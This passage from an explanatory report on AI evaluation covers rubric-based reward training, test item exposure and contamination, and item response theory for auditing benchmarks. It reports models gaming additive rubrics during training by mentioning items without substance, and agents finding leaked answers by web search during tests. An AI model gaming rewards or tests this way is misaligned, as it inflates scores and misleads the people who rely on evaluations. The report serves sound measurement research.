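### Penalties and grouped criteria

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics with and without model-written penalties for mistakes, and the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench either way. They suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter, a task where experts should do better. HealthBench also may not have measured some of the benefit, because it mainly rewards content.

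*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Even a harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about a point.

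Their remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the earlier example, suppose the first group contains the error and four of the five things the concise answer includes, and the second contains the other five things. The concise answer passes the first group and earns 0.5. The long answer includes everything in the first group but makes the error, and it misses one thing in the second, so it earns 0. This works only because the error is in the same group as the advice that matters most.

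To test the idea, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed other parts of the training.

| Training reward | Score on physicians' recurring criteria |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the same criteria | 36.7 |

Changing how the points were combined recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, so verbosity alone doesn't explain the decline. The full method, which rewrites each group and adds a serious failure that cancels the group's credit, reached 36.8. More than half of the loss remained in every case, which is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important faults.

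Stricter grouping also gives the model less to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, every answer got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of answers, so none stood out. Mercor's APEX-Agents test, where missing one criterion fails the task, would probably have this problem if it were used as a training reward for a weak model.

### Rubrics that change

A fixed rubric lets the model repeat any trick that has worked once. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same question face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade them on other benchmarks. These are the results for the largest model,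 where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600:

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Training with the full rubric and stopping at the best point would work better than using dropout and training past that point, so dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell where that point is. Each condition was run only once. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

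Duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If two criteria cover the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of removal, at least one survives 75% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together.

Dropout can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks, and in the earlier example it would rarely make the concise answer score higher. If the long answer includes everything the concise one does plus three more things, and training removes five of the ten criteria at random, the long answer scores higher 68% of the time, the concise one scores higher 6% of the time, and they tie in the rest.

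Some developers go further and update the rubric during training as the model's behaviour changes. This could catch a new trick soon after it appears. But Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that when models write the updates, the rubric and the model can drift together. Mercor uses a slower process that involves people, redirecting its experts after training runs. This avoids that risk only if the experts read the model's answers, because a rising score won't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

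In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a judge confirms that it is bad, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia would then earn full reward until the revision adds a check on the location.

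After up to seven such rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Models trained on the refined rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can find only faults that the attacking model comes up with and the judge detects, and adding a check for each false statement will never cover every possible one.

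Yang, Zhang and colleagues started from machine-written rubrics, but the same procedure could help human experts. A physician who has to imagine every possible fault will miss many, but if shown a bad answer that earns full marks, they could probably say what is wrong with it and add a penalty that covers similar mistakes.

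## What changes when a model has met the items before

A well-written item can still give a misleading score if the test-taker has seen it before. Testers call this item exposure, and it includes seeing close variants as well as exact copies. In exams for people, testing bodies control exposure mainly by limiting how often they use each item. That works less well with language models, because they can be trained on the item itself or on new items written to resemble it, and can also find it online during the test.

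### How testing bodies limit exposure

Many large examinations have been adaptive, meaning that a computer chooses each question according to how the test-taker answered the earlier ones. People sit them on different days, so those who go first can pass questions on. Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, describe two figures that testers use to track this. An item's exposure rate is the share of all tests in which it appears. Test overlap is the share of questions that two test-takers have in common, averaged over all pairs. For a large number of tests,

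overlap = average exposure rate + (variance of exposure rates / average exposure rate)

The average exposure rate is the length of the test divided by the size of the question pool. If each person gets 10 questions from a pool of 100, it is 10%. When the computer uses all 100 questions equally often, the variance of the exposure rates is zero and two people share 10% of their questions on average. When it gives everyone the same 10 questions, the variance is 0.09 and the overlap is 0.1 + 0.09/0.1, or 100%.

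Adaptive tests often reuse the same questions because the computer picks the ones that reveal most about the test-taker. In a simulation with 360 mathematics questions and 20 per test, using every question equally would have given an average overlap of 5.6% between two tests, but the actual overlap was about 30%. A larger pool doesn't reduce the overlap much by itself. In another simulation that Chen and colleagues cite, doubling the pool from 360 to 720 questions reduced it only from 37% to 34%.

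A common remedy is the Sympson–Hetter method of 1985, which separates selecting a question from actually asking it.

1. The testers set a maximum exposure rate, such as 20%.
2. They simulate thousands of tests and count how often the computer selects each question.
3. They give each question a probability of use. A question that the computer selects in 20% of tests or fewer gets a probability of 1. One that it selects in 80% of tests gets 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.
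4. Holding back popular questions makes the computer select others more often, so the testers repeat the simulation and adjust the probabilities until no question goes much above the maximum.
5. In the live test, the computer draws a random number each time it selects a question. It asks the popular question one time in four. Otherwise it sets that question aside for this test-taker and moves on to the next best one.

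The overlap in the 360-question simulation fell below 10% with a maximum of 20% and a rule for balancing topics. Newer methods keep to the maximum more exactly. *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (2009) ranks Sympson–Hetter last of three methods for this, although all three gave almost the same overlap and accuracy.

A cap slows the spread of a question but doesn't stop it, so testers also retire questions. They may do this after a set number of uses, or when people of the same ability start getting a question right more often.

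The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use for admissions, shows what can happen when questions get out. In 2002 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the examination, found that test-takers had posted questions on websites in China and Korea. According to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. Average verbal scores there rose by as much as 100 points, the South China Morning Post reported, on a scale that ran from 200 to 800. (The Lantern, a student newspaper, gives the 100-point figure for China alone.)

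Scores on the other parts of the exam did not rise sharply, according to Government Technology. A stronger group of candidates would probably have done better on those too, though better English teaching could have raised verbal scores alone. But a graduate adviser at the University of Texas said that some Chinese students arrived with high verbal scores and little or no English, which better teaching wouldn't explain. ETS blamed the websites, suspended the computer version in all four places and went back to paper. It later planned to use each question only once and to start the test at the same time worldwide, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats force rejig of US test*.

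### Four ways a model can meet an item

The GRE candidates had to find the leaked questions and memorise them. A model can be exposed to a question in more ways, as the chlorpheniramine item from Downing's study illustrates.

| Kind of exposure | Example | Where an investigator could find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy in training | A flashcard site reproduces the question and key, and the developer trains on the page | Training text |
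| Search during the test | The model looks up the question and opens the flashcard page | Log of pages the model visited |
| Paraphrase in training | "A patient takes an H1 blocker for hay fever. Which of these would you not expect?" | Training text, but only by comparing meanings |
| Made-to-order items | Pharmacologists write 500 new questions about other drugs in the same format | The developer's orders to its suppliers |

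The usual check for contamination, the presence of test items in training data, looks for long runs of identical words. Paraphrasing breaks up those runs, and translation removes them. A developer can have a language model compare meanings instead, but must then decide how similar two items must be to count as a match, since any two questions about antihistamines resemble each other. Made-to-order items contain nothing to match, because their writers copied no text and may even have covered different facts. They share the test's format, its difficulty and its way of deciding what counts as a good answer.

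Outsiders can rarely search a developer's training text, so they search the web instead, as Balepur and colleagues did in their audit of benchmarks.

Training on made-to-order items may be legitimate. A model can learn pharmacology from questions that require working out which receptor a drug blocks, as medical students do from practice questions. But if the order specifies a "not" in the stem and two synonymous options, the model is being coached for one test. Real orders probably contain some of each, which makes the gain from Mercor's training tasks of the "same shape" as its benchmark hard to interpret. A bank that will use the model for exactly the kind of task in the order has little reason to object to such training, but a reader who takes the score as evidence of general financial judgment has been misled.

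### How much seen items add to a score

Suppose a model answers 60% of unseen items correctly and 95% of those it has seen, and it has seen 15% of the test. Its score is then

0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 95 = 65.25%

The score rises by the share of items seen multiplied by the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen items. Here that is 0.15 × 35, or 5.25 points. A stronger model that solves 90% of unseen items would gain 0.75 points from the same exposure. Widespread leaks therefore raise weak models' scores the most and make models look more alike than they are.

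Removing leaked items helps only to the extent that the developer can find them. If a text search finds half of them and the developer drops those, the weaker model's score on the remaining items is 62.8%, still almost three points too high.

It is harder to estimate how much a real model's score is inflated, because nobody can test the same model on the same items both with and without its having seen them. Researchers usually compare its scores on leaked and unleaked items instead, but the leaked ones may be older or easier.

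### Freshly written tests

One way around this is a parallel test, a new set of items that matches the old one in content and difficulty. Scale AI built one in 2024 for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. Its annotators wrote about 1,000 problems, called GSM1k, without a language model, and the researchers checked that these were similar in difficulty to the originals. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised the originals. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all.

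A parallel test, made of new items that match the originals in content and difficulty, can reveal that a model has memorised copies or paraphrases of the old items. It can't detect whether a developer trained the model on items commissioned to resemble the test, because that training helps equally with the old test and the new one.

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, poses a new batch of ten problems each round and publishes them with their solutions afterwards. In October 2026, thirty experts met to grade the third batch. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten, two more than in the previous batch. ProofCouncil, a system built on top of Astra, solved nine. Kimi K3, the only model with downloadable weights in the test, made major errors in every submission, and reviewers found it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025.

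That puts Kimi roughly ten months behind, whereas Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, measured a lag of about four months across general benchmarks. Models with downloadable weights may have benefited more from exposure to public tests. But research mathematics may also be where they are weakest, and this result covers one model and ten problems. A 70% score on ten problems has a typical random error of about 14 points, so Astra's improvement could also be due to luck, or the batch could have been easier.

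### Finding the answer during the test

Many current models can search the web while they work, so a question can leak to them even if it never appeared in their training text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) with six medical benchmarks, mainly using Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could inspect in full. A language model judged whether the pages the agent read contained the answer. On the one benchmark where people checked every question, this judge caught 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

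| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

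When the agent found the answer to a MedMCQA question while searching, it answered correctly about 95% of the time. Dropping those questions lowers its score from 87.3% to about 85%, so leaked answers account for only a small part of its gain from searching. On MedXpertQA, searching raised its score by 12 points, although it found answers to only 1% of the questions. Most of that gain probably comes from looking up medical facts, as a physician would.

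Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, citing Humanity's Last Exam. The figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no search returned a suspicious web address. But a suspicious address may be only a link to a site that hosts datasets. The agent found the answer online for only three of the 149 questions, and excluding those, its score would be 23.3%. The comparison is also valid only if both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with suspicious addresses than on the others, perhaps because it searched longer on hard questions and so came across more of these addresses.

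The researchers also tracked the agent's provisional answers. On MedMCQA, these were right 19% of the time just before the agent read a page containing the answer and 79% of the time just after. This gap somewhat overstates the effect, because steps where the agent had not yet given an answer counted as wrong.

Frequent leaks don't always inflate a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Like the strong model in the worked example, it had almost nothing to gain. Valyu, another commercial agent, had no leaks on the same questions, possibly because it seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%. Limiting an agent to reputable sources therefore doesn't prevent leaks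 if the item writers used the same sources. Wang and colleagues recommend testing all agents in the same closed collection of documents, which makes comparisons fairer but is a weaker test of how well an agent searches the real web.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Keeping a test off the web protects it from search, but someone still has to hold the questions and answers. FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard problems that Epoch AI collected from professional mathematicians. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known this, and Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role publicly. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for a holdout set of 50 problems,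 which Epoch AI was still finalising.

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the company had access to all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of FrontierMath, and to the solutions for all but 53 of them. Of the 48 harder problems in Tier 4, it had access to 28 with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20 completely. If this access helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

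| Model | Part of the benchmark | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds them back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Pro, best of two runs | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Access can't explain that, so the held-out problems are probably easier, or the models were lucky. Only the Tiers 1–3 result suggests an advantage from access, and Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, a difference of less than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance. The results therefore give no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but they don't rule out a small benefit.

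Epoch AI could make a better comparison by running other companies' models on the same two groups of problems. If a rival's model scored 45% on both groups in Tiers 1–3, the groups would seem equally hard, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point difference would look more suspicious. If that model also scored 10 points lower on the held-out group, GPT-5.4 Pro's difference would not be evidence that access had helped it.

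Published work can also contain a shortcut to a private problem. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known of the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, as mathematicians do. The solution is good evidence that the model can use the literature in research, but weaker evidence that it could have found the argument alone.

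Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the second version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. Of the 338 that remain, 12 are public. Outside teams could audit Humanity's Last Exam because they had its questions, but for FrontierMath they have to rely on Epoch AI and its reviewers.

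A holdout also loses its value as models improve. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

### The breach at Mercor

Data companies hold questions, keys and rubrics for many customers at once, so a single theft could expose material from many of them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a security breach in April 2026. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have obtained up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of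 contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

According to Nolan, reports that customers' datasets had leaked were unconfirmed. Two days later, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. In July, Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. None of this establishes that the stolen files included test items or answer keys. If they did, whoever has the files could train models on them, and a search of the public web would find no copies.

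### What each defence costs

| Defence | Main cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private holdout | Experts must write items that few people will ever check | Errors last longer, and testing a company's model on its own servers shows it the questions |
| Rotating items | New items and graders for every round | Small batches of varying difficulty make scores hard to compare over time |
| Adaptive selection | Many models must first answer the items in a pilot | The most informative items get used most |
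| Limits on who holds the key | Cheap, but the test's funder has to accept them | Anyone who has the questions can pay experts to solve them |

Adaptive selection reduces exposure by asking each model fewer questions. *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes how a tester asks the question that the model has closest to a 50% chance of answering correctly, updates the estimate of its ability, and repeats this until the estimate is precise enough. In one study it cites, 50 questions per benchmark led to about as many correct decisions as the full set. But leading models of similar ability would mostly get the same 50, and these would be the first to leak. A tester could use the Sympson–Hetter method to limit how often each question is used, but some of the questions asked would then be somewhat less informative. Adaptive selection also needs an item response model,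 which estimates each question's difficulty from earlier answers, and those estimates go out of date if a question leaks.

Withholding the answer key is most effective when recreating it takes a lot of work. It offers almost no protection for grade-school problems and more for Tier 4 problems, which can take a specialist several days to solve. Even then, a company that spends millions on training data could afford to hire the specialist.

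An answer key is certain not to leak only if nobody has answered the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, or up to $20,400 for a full run, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AIs solved none, so the test can't yet rank most models. The test also can't rule out exposure, because an old paper may contain a solution nobody has noticed. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from repeating a published solution to combining known techniques in a new way, which can be legitimate research. They note that a given proof can be hard to place on this spectrum.

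These defences protect specific questions and answers, so they do little against training tasks made to order. Mercor could keep every task in APEX-Agents secret, replace them all each year, and still sell its customers training tasks written to the same specification.

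## What response data can and cannot reveal about the items

Experts can rarely check every item in a large benchmark, and outsiders can't check a secret benchmark at all. But anyone with response data, a table showing which models answered which items correctly, can look for faulty items without reading them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should have to publish these tables. They are good for finding an item whose response pattern differs from the rest, but much less useful for finding a fault that all the items share.

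### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Testers analyse response data with item response theory. Its common two-parameter version gives the chance of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, usually on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises with ability. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a chance of 1/(1 + exp(0)), or 0.50, and a model with an ability of 2 has a chance of 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.82. If a were only 0.3, the stronger model's chance would be 0.57, and the item would hardly help to tell the two models apart.

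Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so a program estimates them together by searching for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. θ therefore stands for whatever the items have in common, which may not be the construct they were written to measure.

Strong models usually outscore weak ones on an item, but a wrong answer key reverses this pattern. Suppose the item has four options, and a model that doesn't know the answer guesses blindly. Only a guess can match the wrong key, which happens a quarter of the time, and strong models rarely need to guess.

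| Ability (θ) | Chance of knowing the answer | Chance of matching a right key | Chance of matching a wrong key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18% | 39% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 13% |
| 2 | 82% | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 96% | 1% |

With the wrong key, weaker models sometimes pass and the strongest almost always fail, so the estimated discrimination is negative.

### Finding items that don't fit the rest

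AI benchmarks commonly report a model's average score. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out that if this average captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, all the items must measure the same ability. Models that get one item right should then be more likely to get any other item right, so an item that breaks this pattern is suspect.

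The researchers used three statistics to find such items. The item-total correlation measures how closely success on an item is related to the total score. The tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly success on one item is related to success on another, assuming that a continuous ability underlies the right and wrong answers. The researchers averaged this correlation over all pairs that included the item. The scalability coefficient compares an item's associations with the other items to what chance would produce.

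Researchers ranked the items in nine benchmarks by how suspicious they looked under tetrachoric correlation, using answers from 40 to 91 models on each benchmark. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the best case, 84% of a benchmark's reviewed items had a real fault. For comparison, an earlier check of GSM8K had found faults in 88 of 997 items, or 9%.

Some of these faults are hard to notice by reading the question. In one GSM8K item, the answer key was right, but the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, scanning software had misread a seven as a three, so none of the options was correct. Such errors can greatly affect a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and the second-highest after.

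The method became more precise as the researchers added models and drew them from more organisations. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They point out that a sound item can correlate negatively with others if it measures a different skill, so experts still have to review the items that the statistics flag.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys using 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They added a ceiling to each item's curve to represent the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key, then fitted the curve once with the ceiling at 100% and once at 0%. If the curve with the 0% ceiling explained the answers better, stronger models were matching the key less often, and the item was suspect.

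This method flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Leaving aside items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong key. A simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%, so most of the evidence comes from that disagreement.

The study used GPT-5.4 rather than a panel of experts to judge which answer keys were wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models analyzed, although excluding its answers barely changed the results. If it makes the same mistakes as the other strong models, it may have accepted their wrong answers as correct.

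Land and Bikel also tested how many models the method needs. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. But the method can't evaluate an item that every model fails, however many models are used, because there is no difference between the models to analyse. Land and Bikel had to remove 27 such items and inspect them by hand. The 85 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam that all 29 models got wrong would also need to be inspected by hand.

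Land and Bikel treated the keys in GPQA Diamond as correct, because independent experts had confirmed them, but the method still flagged six of its 165 items. On these items, weaker models had spread their guesses over the options, while stronger ones had converged on a plausible wrong answer. Response data can't distinguish this pattern from the one a wrong key produces. Items on which experts are right and strong models share a misconception may be among the most valuable in a test, but this method marks them as suspicious.

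Flagged items can also help detect whether a model has been exposed to a benchmark's data. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, matched 78% of the apparently wrong keys in benchmarks that test preferences between answers, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developer may have trained it on the benchmark or on closely related data, but Land and Bikel can't rule out that it shares the benchmark's way of choosing answers.

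Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used discrimination to avoid faulty items instead of finding them. They estimated a and b for six benchmarks from the answers of 102 models. Their program then chose items for each new model by how much information they would give about its ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item with a discrimination (a) of 1.5 gives 25 times as much information as one with a = 0.3 when a model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly. Items with wrong answer keys usually have low discrimination, so the program rarely selected them. Its 100-item tests from MMLU contained an average of 0.01 known errors, compared with 0.75 for random selections.

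The tests also predicted more accurately how models would rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten items per test, predicted ranks were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 using accuracy on random items. This is useful evidence, but a clue common to both benchmarks would also help one predict the other. A program that selects items for their agreement with the rest will also avoid sound but unusual items along with the mislabelled ones.

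### When models succeed on different items

The two-parameter formula assumes that a stronger model has a better chance on every item. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) relaxed this assumption with a method that places models and items on a map. A model has a better chance on nearby items than its overall ability would suggest. They applied the method to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

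Items on the map often clustered by their correct answer. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 items whose answer is "yes" and 128 whose answer is "no". The model BgGPT got every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores were nearly equal, at 49% and 51%. The data don't include the models' answers, but each model seems to have given the same answer to every item.

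A model's tendency to favour particular answers can change its ranking. Two models differed by only 14 right answers, but when the researchers removed the estimated effect of this tendency, one fell from 396th place to 814th and the other rose from 344th to 97th.

Their correction doesn't necessarily produce a better ranking. In a separate test of 18 models, the researchers compared the results with a ranking based on scoring the full text of each option, without letter labels. The correction reduced agreement with that ranking from 0.98 to 0.90. Changing a test's format may therefore work better than trying to subtract its effects afterwards.

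A single model can also create an apparent pattern in response data. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) analysed 24 models and found that the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a weaker pattern remained when that model was excluded.

### Items that favour one group

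An item shows differential item functioning, a failure of measurement invariance in that item, when it favours one group over another of equal ability. A group's lower overall score does not by itself show this, since the group may have less of the ability being measured.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for such items in HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They sorted models into three bands by their overall tendency to refuse, then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in the same band. A few items seemed to favour one developer.

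Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on how they handled the same type of request. HarmBench combines direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. A statistical model with a separate ability for each type predicted withheld results better than any with a single ability. Two AI models with the same total score can therefore have different strengths, which makes some items look unfair. The comparison could also have missed real differences, because each band contained fewer than four Anthropic models on average.

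Languages can serve as groups too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares English items with their counterparts in other languages. On average, 48% of the items in MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 32% of those in MMLU differed from their English versions by more than the models' overall weakness in the language could explain. Poor translation could cause this, or the models may have seen less text about the topic in that language.

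These comparisons need a set of fair items to establish which test-takers are equally able, and nobody knows in advance which items are fair. *A different view on DIF* (2010) argues that this kind of difference in difficulty has meaning only relative to other items. If every item favours one developer's models by the same amount, those models look more able. If nine items out of ten do so, the tenth looks biased against them, although it is the only fair one. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2025) avoids choosing the fair items first by treating the problem as a search for outliers, which works well when most items are fair.

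### What benchmark scores have in common

Factor analysis is a way to look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations between scores. If models that score higher in algebra also tend to score higher in geometry, both scores may depend on mathematical ability. A second factor in a test meant to measure one thing may be an unintended influence, such as tolerance of confusing wording.

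Recent studies of models usually find one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only five benchmarks and 19 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to two further factors. The methods differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

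The size of the factor also depends on the tests. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks that psychologists use with people, and the largest component accounted for only 39% of the variation. So benchmarks may seem to have more in common partly because developers choose similar ones.

The large factor may reflect a broad ability that improves as models get bigger. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *AI Cartography*, where scores on the factor rose steadily with model size across more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. But they also found pairs of items whose results were more strongly correlated than the general factor and the separate benchmarks could explain. The cause might be a shared format, overlapping knowledge or something else, and the correlations alone don't show which.

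Differences between the contributors who submitted the models accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, twice as much as differences in model architecture. Contributors use different training data and methods, so their effect on scores could reflect real differences in the models' skill, preparation for the benchmarks or both. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models on the general factor, only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of them stayed in the top 10%.

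### A habit that every writer shares

Testers often report how well a test's items agree with one another, which they call internal consistency. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For items with equal variances,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r the average correlation between two of them. A high value is generally a good sign. *AGC-Bench* (2026), for instance, reports an alpha of 0.96 across six areas of creativity, and the result stayed almost as high when its developers checked for effects of the scoring method.

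But a shared flaw can raise alpha. Suppose a test has ten pharmacology questions, and knowledge contributes 1 unit of variance to the score on each question while chance contributes 4. Each question also gives away its answer in some way, and differences in how well models exploit this add another unit. In one version, every question has its own unrelated clue. In the other, all the writers have learned to include two synonymous options, so a model that exploits this in one question tends to do so in all ten. In both versions, the ability to exploit clues is unrelated to knowledge.

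| Version of the test | Average correlation (r) | Alpha | Share of score variance due to knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clues | 0.20 | 0.71 | 71% |
| A different clue in each question | 0.17 | 0.67 | 67% |
| The same clue in every question | 0.33 | 0.83 | 42% |

The test with the shared clue is the best of the three by the usual standard, even though most of the variation in its scores has nothing to do with pharmacology. This is one possible reason Downing's flawed items were more reliable than the sound ones in three of four examinations.

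If an expert repairs one of the ten questions, the repaired question looks like the worst of them statistically. Its average correlation with the others is 0.18, while the flawed ones average 0.32. Truong and colleagues' method would list it first for review, and Hofmann and colleagues' program would tend not to select it. Deleting it would raise alpha from 0.81 to 0.82, despite making the test shorter.

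Factor analysis wouldn't help if all ten questions had the clue. It would find a single factor that combined knowledge and skill at exploiting synonyms, in the same proportions on every question. A second factor could appear if about half the questions lacked the clue and enough models had taken the test. Someone would still have to read the questions to find out what that factor represented, as Luo and colleagues did when they compared their map with the answer keys.

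The same problem can affect rubrics. If every writer at a company gives points for caveats, a model that adds them will score well on all the company's tasks, and scores will be consistent across those tasks. A criterion that penalises an unnecessary caveat will then look like the faulty one.

### Few models with similar training

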